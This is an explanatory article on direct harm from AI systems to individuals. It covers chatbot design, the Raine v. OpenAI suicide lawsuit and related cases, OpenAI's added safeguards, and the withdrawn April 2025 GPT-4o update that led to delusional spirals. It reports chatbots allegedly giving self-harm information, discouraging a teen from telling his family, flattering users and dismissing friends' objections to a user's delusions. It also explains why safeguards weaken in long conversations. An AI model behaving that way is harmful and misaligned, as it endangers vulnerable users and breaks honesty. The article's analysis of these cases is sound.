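# Direct harm to individuals from the AI systems they use or encounter

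## What direct harm from an AI system means

Direct harm from an AI system is damage to an identifiable person that results from what the system says, shows, decides or does to or about that person. An AI system is software whose output (such as an answer, a picture, a score or a turn of a steering wheel) comes from patterns it learned from data. The damage can be bodily injury or death, lost money, a false accusation, the exposure of something private, or serious distress. For example, a man suffers direct harm if he follows a chatbot's wrong advice about his medicine and ends up in hospital. A shopper also suffers direct harm if staff throw her out because a facial recognition system wrongly matched her to a thief.

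Direct harm to individuals differs from harm to society at large. If a firm buys software that does its bookkeepers' work and then dismisses them, each bookkeeper suffers a real loss. But that loss follows from the firm's decision about the work, and the software's output was neither addressed to the bookkeepers nor about them. If the same firm uses a program to score job applications and the program wrongly marks down one applicant, she has suffered direct harm. Harm can be direct no matter how many people it affects, so a fault that injures a million users one at a time causes a million direct harms.

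Direct harm also differs from catastrophic risk. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) follows the European Union's AI Act in using "systemic risk" for threats to aspects of society, such as public health or security, whose harms can spread rapidly along the chain of firms that build and use AI. The most extreme are catastrophes such as an epidemic started with AI's help. Researchers study these through tests and forecasts because none has happened, whereas direct harms have already occurred and are documented in medical records, chat logs and court files.

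Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) drew on more than 1,500 documented incidents and issues for *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, and they warn that separating direct from indirect effects is harder than it looks. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, deals with this difficulty through a coding rule that records whoever suffered most directly and never treats an object, such as an account or a website, as the victim.

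### Three positions and four routes

A person can encounter an AI system as a user, a subject or a bystander. A user chooses to operate the system. A subject is someone whom the system describes, depicts or judges, whether or not that person uses it. A bystander is someone physically or digitally in the way of a system that someone else operates. A woman could be all three in one day if she asks a chatbot for a recipe, an insurer's software scores her claim, and a driverless car passes her at a crossing.

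*AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for assessing AI risk, makes a similar division into users, subjects and the general public. It describes subjects as having little or no control over the system or access to its data, and members of the public as often unaware that the system has harmed them. This limits some methods of prevention, because an on-screen warning, an age check or terms and conditions can protect only someone who is looking at the product.

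Harm reaches people by four routes:

- **What a system says or shows.** A user acts on a false answer, or strangers see a fabricated picture of a real person.
- **The relationship a user forms with it.** No single message need be harmful. The damage builds up over weeks, as the chatbot takes the place of friends or sleep.
- **The judgement it makes about a person.** A program matches a face, scores an application or labels someone a fraud, and other people act on the result.
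- **The action it takes.** A car brakes too late, or an agent (an AI system that acts through software, for instance by sending email or buying things) deletes the wrong files.

The routes by which harm reaches people can overlap. *Affective AI Safety* (2026), a paper on emotional harm, points out that a chatbot which endorses its user's existing beliefs can change how that user treats other people. If a chatbot repeatedly takes a husband's side when he describes a quarrel with his wife, he may treat her worse, even if she has never used the chatbot. She is a subject of those conversations, and the harm reaches her through the user.

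### How many people use chatbots

OpenAI's ChatGPT passed a billion weekly users in August 2026, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. Schwartz (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* that Adam Fry, the company's product lead, put the figure at 1.2 billion in November. The chief executive of Google's parent company said in October that the Gemini app had reached a billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Meta claimed a billion monthly users for Meta AI in May 2025, and xAI's Grok had 117 million as of March 2026.

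These counts can't be added into a total, because many people use several chatbots and the companies count differently. A weekly count is stricter than a monthly one. Outside estimates can also be far lower than a company's figure. The News in Data compares Google's May figure of 900 million monthly Gemini users with an estimate of 662 million from the analytics firm Sensor Tower. Anthropic publishes no user count for Claude, but Sensor Tower estimated about 245 million.

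Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February. About half of the adults used chatbots, and roughly a quarter used them every day. ChatGPT was used by 44%, up from 34% a year earlier. In the same survey, 20% of adults said they asked chatbots for medical advice, 10% sought emotional support and 4% sought companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*). Among adults under 30, one in five got emotional support from chatbots (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*). Teenagers use chatbots more than adults do. In a 2025 Pew survey, 64% of American teens used them, according to JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the technology commission of Virginia's legislature.

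Many people also encounter AI without seeking it out. Gottfried and colleagues found that six in ten adults had read the AI summaries above search results, and another tenth were unsure whether they had. About one in five owned a doorbell with AI features that films whoever comes to the door.

### The parts of a consumer chatbot

A chatbot uses a language model, which calculates how likely each possible next word or piece of a word is, given the text so far. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. Developers train the model on huge quantities of books, web pages and other writing. Because the system picks words partly by chance, the same question can produce different answers, and even the developer cannot know in advance exactly what a user will read. A likely sentence can also be false, and engineers call a model's fluent falsehoods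 hallucinations. Many chatbots now search the web first, which gives the model better material, but they still generate the reply in the same way.

After this training, a model continues text but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further on human approval, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People choose which of two answers they prefer. A second model learns to predict those choices and scores any answer. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers.

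If people like hearing that they are right, the scores will favour agreement, and training can turn that mild preference into a strong habit. Suppose a frank answer and a flattering one start out equally likely, and raters choose the flattering one 60% of the time. The usual formula sets the gap between their scores at the logarithm of the odds, ln(60/40), or about 0.405. Training pushes the model towards the higher-scoring answer, while a penalty keeps it close to its earlier behaviour. In theory, the flattering answer becomes e^(gap/penalty weight) times as likely as the frank one. With a weight of 0.1, that is nearly 60 times as likely. These numbers are invented, and real raters also reward accuracy.

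Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. It differs from politeness, since a chatbot can be warm and still tell a user that his sums are wrong. JCOTS cites research in which models trained to be more sycophantic made more errors. It also describes an experiment that assigned 3,000 people to different groups to talk with chatbots. Those who received uncritical affirmation later found dealing with other people more of an effort and were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. Removing all of that warmth would have a drawback, though, since it may help someone who is afraid of being judged to think a problem through.

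The company that runs a chatbot, called its operator, gives it instructions before the conversation begins, and users do not normally see them. These instructions may give the chatbot a name and tone, limit it to questions about airline bookings, or specify how it should respond when someone mentions self-harm. The operator may have built the model or may rent it from another company, so it can be hard to determine who is responsible for a bad answer.

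For each new reply, the system feeds the model the instructions, followed by everything the user and chatbot have written so far, up to a limit. Engineers call this text the context. A false claim that nobody challenged in the tenth message can still be part of the context for the two-hundredth, and if the user and chatbot have treated it as true for hours, they are likely to continue. JCOTS notes that some research suggests long exchanges make harm more likely and can cause built-in safeguards to fail.

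An AI system with memory saves notes about the user or looks up passages from old chats, then adds them to the context of a new conversation. This spares people from repeating themselves, but someone who opens a new chat for a second opinion may get an answer influenced by the first conversation.

Separate programs called classifiers usually monitor the messages. They sort text into categories, typically by scoring each message and acting when the score passes a threshold. If a message scores high for suicidal intent, the system might block a reply, show a helpline number or alert a human reviewer. A low threshold catches more real emergencies but also produces more false positives, where the classifier flags something that isn't there. Gipiškis and colleagues describe ChatGPT as a system of this kind, in which a model works together with a content filter. When something goes wrong, it helps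 to ask which part failed. The model may have produced text that the filter should have stopped, or the filter may have detected the danger and nobody acted on it.

People tend to treat a chatbot as a person, even when they don't believe the software is alive. Psychologists call this anthropomorphism. Humans respond to language as a social signal, and chatbots write "I", express sympathy and keep a consistent personality. Some of this is deliberate, since developers tune a model's character to make it more appealing. JCOTS concludes that there is no sensible way to separate products sold as companions from general chatbots that people use for company. It cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that people seeking emotional support mostly used general-purpose products, and only 5% used chatbots marketed for companionship. Anthropomorphism makes sycophancy more dangerous, because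 people give more weight to agreement when it seems to come from a friend rather than a machine.

### Hazard, incident and harm

A restaurant puts a chatbot on its website. The kitchen later starts adding peanuts to a sauce, but nobody updates the ingredient list in the chatbot's instructions, and customers who ask still get the answer that the sauce is free of nuts. The outdated answer is a hazard, a feature or event that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so. Then a customer with a peanut allergy asks about the sauce, gets the same answer, eats it and has a severe reaction. That is an incident, an event in which an AI system's use or failure led to harm. The harm is her reaction, a night in hospital and the bill. If a waiter had stopped her before she ate the sauce, the wrong answer would have remained a hazard.

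The OECD's *Name it to tame it* separates incidents from hazards in the same way, though it also counts harm that a system causes indirectly. Gipiškis and colleagues define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, so the same wrong ingredient list carries more risk at a busy restaurant than at an empty one.

### Reading the evidence

Much of what the public knows about direct harm comes from lawsuits, and some court documents are much stronger evidence than others. If the customer sues, her case opens with a complaint. It contains allegations, which are her side's account of what happened, written to support her claim. The complaint may quote real messages, but her lawyers chose which ones, and the restaurant can deny any of the allegations.

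In an American court, the restaurant may first ask the judge to dismiss the case. The judge then generally assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether the law could give her a remedy. A refusal to dismiss lets the case continue but does not establish that the chatbot gave the answer or that she relied on it. A judge or jury usually decides those facts at trial after weighing evidence from both sides, and in a civil case the standard is normally what is more likely than not. Many cases settle before trial, which usually leaves the facts undecided.

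Even when nobody disputes the sequence of events, the cause of the harm remains open to question. Suppose the printed menu contained the same mistake and the customer had already decided to eat the sauce after reading it. The chatbot's answer contributed by reassuring her, but she would have eaten the sauce anyway. Under a stricter test, which lawyers call "but-for" causation, something counts as a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it. More than one thing can pass this test. If the menu had contained no error, the chatbot's answer would pass, and so would the manager's failure to update the list.

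The answer also depends on what the system is compared with. Without a chatbot, the customer might have asked a waiter or nobody. A better chatbot would have shown her a warning to check with the kitchen. A claim that a product was badly designed often relies on a comparison with a safer version, while a claim that people would be better off without chatbots requires a comparison with having none. A chat log can show exactly what the system produced, but not what the person would have done otherwise.

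Researchers face the same problem on a larger scale. Many studies of chatbots and mental health use small or unrepresentative samples, follow people for only days or weeks, and examine products that have changed by the time the results appear. Researchers may find that heavy users are lonelier but be unable to tell whether the chatbot made them lonely or they used it more because they were already lonely. The number of users also makes it harder to identify what caused a harm. If one in a million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users suffered a harm, that would be 1,200 people, but a great many users would have fallen ill whatever software they used.

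The amount of proof needed depends on the decision. JCOTS found little evidence so far of general causal links between chatbot design and emotional harm. It still recommended legislation because it judged the extreme cases serious enough to act on and wanted companies to disclose the data that would settle the question. A court that awards damages to one family needs evidence of what caused that family's loss.

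## ChatGPT and users who are suicidal

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after about seven months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, found the chats when they searched his devices. They sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August and amended their complaint in October. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. *Raine v. OpenAI* is now one of dozens of similar lawsuits. OpenAI has added several safeguards since the family sued.

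### What the Raine family alleges

Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed for the family, describes how Adam began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024, asking about geometry, chemistry and the Renaissance. In October he asked about California's driving rules. Late that autumn he wrote that he was lonely and anxious, and that he had felt nothing when his grandmother and his dog died. Then he began to write about suicide. The family alleges that ChatGPT began giving him information about methods in January 2025, continued the conversation after he uploaded photographs of his injuries, and discouraged him from letting his family know. By March he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on it.

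The lawsuit attributes these replies to a defective design. GPT-4o, the model Adam used, saved notes about him by default, wrote like a sympathetic friend and tended to agree with him. His parents' lawyers argue that these features made ChatGPT a substitute for the people around him. They quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become too supportive, though OpenAI was referring to an update released two weeks after Adam died. They also allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety tests into one week to launch the model in May 2024, a day before a Google event.

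Other allegations concern monitoring. OpenAI's classifiers scored every message Adam sent and, by Edelson PC's count, flagged 377 for self-harm. Of these, 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. Yet an image he uploaded on the morning of his death scored 0%. The lawyers say OpenAI never stopped a conversation, although ChatGPT routinely refuses requests for copyrighted text.

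These counts suggest that the information needed to spot the danger was available. They don't show how easily anyone could have picked Adam out, because that depends on how many other users had a similar pattern of flags. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

The amended complaint also accuses OpenAI of deliberately loosening its rules. From July 2022, the company's guidelines required the model to refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. In May 2024 OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec, a rulebook for its models' behavior. It instructed the model to let people feel heard, encourage them to seek support, give them crisis resources and not "change or quit the conversation". A revision in February 2025 left self-harm off the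 list of disallowed content and put it in a section on taking extra care in risky situations. The family's lawyers say that Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

How much the rules changed is open to dispute. The 2022 guidelines covered requests for harmful content, which is narrower than any conversation about suicide, and under the 2025 version the model still "must not encourage or enable self-harm". If ChatGPT gave the replies that the family describes, it broke the newer rule too. The lawyers respond that an instruction never to leave the conversation made such failures more likely. The rise in Adam's use is consistent with their account, but also with an illness that was getting worse for other reasons.

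### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI answered the lawsuit on November 25, 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argued that a full reading of the chats shows that ChatGPT did not cause the death. It said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts going back several years before he first used it. It also said he had obtained information about suicide elsewhere, including from another AI system and a website. According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), Adam told ChatGPT in the weeks before he died that he had repeatedly reached out to people in his life.

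The company also relies on its terms of use, which prohibit asking ChatGPT for advice about self-harm. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes OpenAI as attributing any harm to Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". It is hard to see how the use was unforeseeable, since OpenAI says it has trained its models since early 2023 to respond to people who write about hurting themselves.

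The 100 referrals are a stronger point, because they show that a safeguard often worked. But giving a helpline number doesn't make a dangerous message an hour later safe, so OpenAI's count and the family's allegations could both be correct. Edelson PC counters that ChatGPT's own messages mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam's did. That number is also hard to interpret, since a message urging him to call a suicide helpline would presumably add to it.

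Only the transcripts can show how the good and bad replies related to each other. OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the Raine family's original complaint had used selective portions of the chats, and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal. In a December update, it said that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed.

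### Why long conversations are harder to make safe

*Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which OpenAI published on the day the Raines sued the company, listed the safeguards that ChatGPT already had. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse to give instructions for self-harm and to respond with empathy. ChatGPT referred people to helplines, such as 988 in the United States and Samaritans in the UK, and classifiers blocked some replies that broke the rules. OpenAI acknowledged that these safeguards worked better in short exchanges. ChatGPT might correctly give a helpline number when someone first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

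OpenAI wrote that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. The model's context, the text it works from, changes during a chat, though the model does not. The context is mostly the operator's instructions and one question at the second message, but by the five-hundredth it may contain weeks of intimacy, dark humour and replies from the model that went slightly too far. The model tends to continue in the same way, and training that consisted mostly of short exchanges gives it little practice at departing from an established pattern.

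Tests that use a single prompt can miss failures that appear in longer conversations. Edelson PC cites figures that OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-4o behaved safely in 100% of tests with a single prompt asking for self-harm instructions, but in 73.5% of tests with several rounds of conversation. The longer tests may also have contained harder requests, so length may not explain the whole drop. Even so, the perfect score on the older, single-prompt test was a poor guide to how ChatGPT would behave in use.

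A classifier that judges each message separately can also miss danger that becomes clear only over several messages. Suppose one user in a thousand is in danger, and a certain kind of bleak message is three times as common from people in danger as from everyone else. After one such message, the chance that its sender is in danger is still only about 0.3%, far too low to raise an alarm. A classifier that starts again with each message never gets beyond that figure, but if each message counts as new evidence, the odds triple every time and the chance reaches about 69% after seven messages.

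A user's messages are not fully independent of each other. A novelist working on a dark chapter might send seven grim messages in a row, and a system that added them up would flag her. Designers therefore have to decide how far back the system should look and how much an old message should count. OpenAI also reported that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and let through a reply they should have blocked.

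The Raines' lawyers accept that safeguards weaken over long conversations, but they call the company's emphasis on this a distraction from the changed rules and say that ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning even in a first exchange. Better memory of earlier warning signs should help if the problem is mainly length, but if the rules were at fault, OpenAI would need to restore a firm point at which ChatGPT stops discussing suicide and directs the person to human help. A group of clinicians recommended something similar in an open letter in September 2025. They wanted ChatGPT to respond to any suicidal statement by saying that it is not human and directing the person to someone they trust or to 988.

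### The safeguards OpenAI has added

**Parental controls** came first, in September 2025. A parent who links their account to a teenager's can adjust some settings. The Raines' lawyers called the controls superficial because parents have to find them and switch them on, and wrote that the controls did not alert parents when a child discussed suicide. However, OpenAI's later *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) says that parents receive safety notifications about their teenagers' use. These notifications can reach only families that have linked their accounts.

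**Age prediction**, which OpenAI began rolling out in January 2026, is meant to protect teenagers without relying on their parents to act. A classifier estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the age they gave, how long the account has existed and the hours when they are active. ChatGPT applies its teenage protections to users classified as under 18, and misclassified adults can remove them by verifying their age. If the classifier wrongly placed 2% of a billion adults in the teenage group, it would restrict 20 million of them. A more lenient threshold would restrict fewer adults but miss more children. Knowing a user's age also helps only if the system acts on it. The Raines allege that ChatGPT's memory had already recorded that Adam was 16.

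OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (May 7, 2026) describes **Trusted Contact**, an optional feature for adults. A user nominates one adult, such as a friend or relative, who has a week to accept. If the monitoring system later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and offers ways to start a conversation with that person. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case. If they agree that it is serious, the contact receives a short message, without chat details, saying that self-harm came up in a worrying way and asking them to check in on the user. OpenAI aims to complete each review in under an hour.

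Human review should reduce false alarms, and the warning gives the user a chance to call someone first. But an hour is a long time in an emergency, and OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* tells users that the feature is not an emergency service. Users must also have nominated a contact in advance, which people with nobody to nominate can't do, and some who know that a friend may hear about a conversation will write less openly. OpenAI had already faced a similar problem in deciding whether to involve the police. In August 2025 it said that it did not refer self-harm cases to them, out of respect for users' privacy, though it might do so when a user threatened someone else.

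**Safety summaries**, which OpenAI announced a week after Trusted Contact, deal directly with risk that builds up over time. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes them as short factual notes about earlier warning signs. A separate model writes one when a conversation raises a serious safety concern. If the user later asks something that looks ordinary in a new chat, the system can give the note to ChatGPT, which may refuse part of the request or steer the person towards help. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and says they are not part of ChatGPT's general memory. It also trained ChatGPT to give more weight to warning signs from earlier in the same conversation.

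### How much the summaries help

OpenAI tested these changes on simulated conversations in which the danger became clear only gradually. In long single conversations about suicide and self-harm, what it calls "safe-response performance" improved by 50%. Across separate conversations, it improved by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. For threats to other people, the corresponding improvements were 16% in single conversations and 52% across separate ones.

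OpenAI gave no starting rates with these gains. In 100 long test conversations, a 50% gain could mean that the number of safe responses rose from 20 to 30, or from 60 to 90. Because the new rate cannot exceed 100%, the old rate in long conversations was at most 66.7% (100% divided by 1.5). The same calculation gives a maximum of 71.9% for separate conversations. Before the update, ChatGPT therefore failed to give the intended response in at least a third of the long tests and at least 28% of the others.

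That calculation assumes that OpenAI meant a relative rise in the share of safe responses. If it meant a rise in percentage points, the share in the long tests started at 50% or lower. If it meant that failures fell by half, the share could have started anywhere, including at 98%. The relative reading fits best, because OpenAI says that the tests measured how often the model gave the intended safe response.

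Even a full set of rates would describe deliberately difficult cases, and ChatGPT presumably fails much less often in everyday use. OpenAI also had the summaries graded in more than 4,000 evaluations, where they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. Some therefore contained mistakes, which could make ChatGPT needlessly wary of someone who is in no danger. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries.

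These results come from the company's own tests of its May 2026 models. Each new model needs testing again, preferably by outsiders and in long conversations. A RAND study put separate questions to chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, a method that can show whether a model recognises a dangerous request but not how its answers change over several weeks. The study's lead author, Ryan McBain, warned that a harmless conversation can develop in many directions (Fortune, August 2025).

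### The coordinated California cases

After the Raines' lawsuit, two legal groups filed seven more in November 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that these concerned six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The same groups had brought the first wrongful-death case against the chatbot company Character.AI. They asked the California courts to put their cases under one judge.

In the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy agreed on February 3 to coordinate 12 cases as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431 (JCCP 5431). OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. Coordination lets one judge handle the evidence and legal arguments that the cases share, such as those about how OpenAI designed GPT-4o, while each family keeps its own claim and must prove its own loss. It can also delay a family that sued early, because the order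 put every case on hold until a new judge took over.

By July there were about two dozen cases, and the plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge, Ethan Schulman, to expect 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August he approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side against OpenAI and Microsoft (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). The total had reached 33 by December 1 (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

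Mathias Habib was 15 when he died in April 2026. He had used ChatGPT since 2023, at first for schoolwork and photo captions. His family's lawsuit, *Habib v. OpenAI*, alleges that after he mentioned a book about the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT acted as a philosophical mentor and began to romanticise death. His father, Charbel, told KQED for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. The family alleges that when Mathias wrote about suicide in late March, ChatGPT did not end the conversation or alert anyone.

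Mathias died after OpenAI introduced parental controls but a few weeks before it announced safety summaries. If the allegations are accurate, his case also shows that checking for a list of alarming words would catch little, because a discussion of Stoic ethics can look like homework. In February, OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgement on the coordinated cases as a whole, saying that first filings often leave out many of the circumstances.

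One dispute before Judge Schulman is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, so strict product liability does not apply. Under strict product liability, the families would have to prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that OpenAI was careless. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a legal analysis, notes that courts have usually treated software as a service. The families reply that their complaint is about design choices, such as making the chatbot emotionally intimate. If OpenAI wins this argument, the families could still claim negligence, but they would have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care.

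### The state lawsuits

On October 14, 2026, eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) each sued OpenAI in their own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the states share lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages. Florida had sued over similar concerns in June, so courts in nine states may consider many of the same claims.

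The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. Their examples include ChatGPT encouraging suicide and violence, giving dangerous medical advice and reinforcing delusions. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. According to Bot Mutiny's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Coached Children to Harm Themselves* (2026), the states want money and changes to how the product works for young users. OpenAI disputes the claims and says it has built industry-leading protections for different ages.

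A claim about misleading the public can be easier to prove than a claim about a death. A state generally has to show what the company said and that it was likely to deceive people, which internal test results might establish. It doesn't have to show that any particular teenager would have lived if the company had been more candid.

### Did ChatGPT cause these deaths?

American courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, which breaks the causal link between a defendant's conduct and the death. They make exceptions, for example when the defendant had a duty to prevent the suicide. Families suing OpenAI therefore need to show both that ChatGPT's replies made a difference and that OpenAI is legally responsible for the death.

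OpenAI's strongest evidence in Adam Raine's case is his history of suicidal thoughts. Someone who has had such thoughts for years may be in grave danger whatever software he uses. That history doesn't rule out ChatGPT as a cause of his death or excuse any fault on OpenAI's part, but it does make it harder to judge whether Adam would have survived that spring with a safer chatbot.

OpenAI's point about other sources answers only some of the allegations. If Adam could find the same information on a website, getting it from ChatGPT may have made little difference. But a website would not have spent hours a day discussing his feelings, or discouraged him from telling his family. If the transcripts support the allegation that ChatGPT discouraged him, it is the more damaging one, because someone who knew might have stepped in. OpenAI would reply that, by his own account, he had already reached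 out to people without getting help.

The number of deaths among users can't show whether ChatGPT affects their risk of suicide either. Altman estimated in September 2025 that about 1,500 people a week probably talked to ChatGPT about suicide and still died. He assumed that a tenth of the roughly 15,000 people who die by suicide worldwide each week used ChatGPT. His estimate would be the same if ChatGPT had no effect. To detect an effect, researchers would need to compare similar people who had different versions of the chatbot, and OpenAI could do this when it introduces a safeguard to some users before others.

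Some people also say that a chatbot helped them. Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika and reported in 2024 that 3% said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. The students had chosen to use the app, there was no comparison group, and Replika is a different product from ChatGPT. Still, the finding is a reason to be cautious about simply ending every conversation that turns to suicide. Someone who writes to a chatbot because they can't face talking to a person may take a flat refusal as another rejection. The clinicians' proposal would avoid some of that by giving the person somewhere else to turn, but OpenAI's published tests don't measure whether people make the call.

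## Chatbots that confirm delusions

Two weeks after Adam Raine died, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. In explaining the mistake, OpenAI described in unusual detail how a chatbot comes to agree with people too readily. Such agreement is dangerous for someone who is starting to believe something false.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

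OpenAI rolled out the update on April 24 and 25, 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions.

The problem came from how OpenAI scored the model's answers during training. Each score combines several signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, alongside changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

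A modest change of weights can reverse which answer wins. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal carries 80% of the weight, the frank answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If it carries only 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. (These numbers are invented.)

Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and safety, asked expert staff to try it, and gave it to a small number of users. None of the automated tests OpenAI used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release mainly covered harm by malicious users. Some of the staff said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the trial users liked it, and OpenAI launched it.

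The user trial was badly suited to catching flattery, because it relied on thumbs-up ratings, choices between pairs of answers and patterns of use, and a flattering chatbot can do well on all three. OpenAI had used its customers' approval both to train the model and to test it.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had recognised a problem. It changed ChatGPT's standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. In a longer account, OpenAI conceded that launching had been "the wrong call" and that it should have listened to its testers. It also admitted that it had not announced the update properly and had only recently recognised how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. OpenAI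 promised to block future launches over problems of personality or honesty, even when the metrics were favourable.

### How a delusional spiral builds

Psychiatrists define a delusion as a fixed belief that a person keeps despite conflicting evidence. In a delusional spiral, a user and a chatbot build and reinforce such a belief over a long exchange. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines how this can happen, using the conversations of 19 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically.

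These conversations often start with something ordinary. One person asked for career advice, another was writing a screenplay, and several were curious about physics. At this stage the user may be unsure of an idea and want to know whether it makes sense.

The chatbot then validates the idea, usually by restating it in grander terms. When one user wondered in passing whether an AI's inability to feel stillness might be relevant to sentience, the chatbot called this "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy".

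An idea looks more solid when a chatbot elaborates on it. The chatbot can produce a name, equations and a research plan in seconds, and these become part of the context for its next reply. One user asked for mind-blowing insights and got a new framework called "Stillness Wave Theory", which the user and the chatbot then developed together. Someone without training in physics can mistake pages of technical prose for confirmation.

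Many spirals come to include a claim that the user or the chatbot is special. One chatbot compared a man's supposed method of faster-than-light travel to Einstein's work. Other chatbots described themselves as awakened or conscious. A user who accepts this sees the chatbot's agreement as the testimony of a superior mind that has chosen to confide in them, rather than the output of a program trained to please.

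Once a user holds a delusion, friends and relatives who disagree are a threat to it. One user showed the chatbot articles and accounts from acquaintances that contradicted its claims about sentience. The chatbot dismissed them and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had found something others wanted to suppress. A person who believes this can take a friend's objection as further proof, and may find agreement only from the chatbot.

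*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a paper on chatbots and mental health, describes this kind of drift as happening over days or weeks, usually without a single tipping point. A user who read any one message on its own might see nothing alarming.

Careful reasoning protects people less than one might expect. Suppose someone gives an idea a 5% chance of being right and assumes that a knowledgeable listener is twice as likely to endorse a good idea as a bad one. Each independent endorsement then doubles the odds, and after six of them the person should be about 77% sure. The arithmetic is correct, but a sycophantic chatbot would have endorsed the idea whether it was good or bad, so its six endorsements are not evidence that the idea is right.

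Kartik Chandra and colleagues built a mathematical model of such conversations in 2026. Their simulated user could spiral into a false belief even though it weighed evidence perfectly. This could happen even when the chatbot gave only true information, because it could choose which truths to mention, and even when the user knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic. The model covers only idealised reasoners, but the result suggests that a warning label wouldn't solve the problem.

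### What 391,562 messages contained

The 19 people's logs held 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Some of them had answered a survey that Moore and colleagues advertised between September 2025 and January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say AI has harmed them emotionally. GPT-4o accounted for 81% of the chats whose model the researchers could identify. Half of the conversations had no more than 14 messages, but the longest had 5,067.

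The team read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, each defining something a message might contain, such as the chatbot claiming to have feelings. They then used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to score messages from 0 to 10 on each code, with the three previous messages as context. They counted a score of at least 7 as a match, or at least 9 for the codes about harm and a few others.

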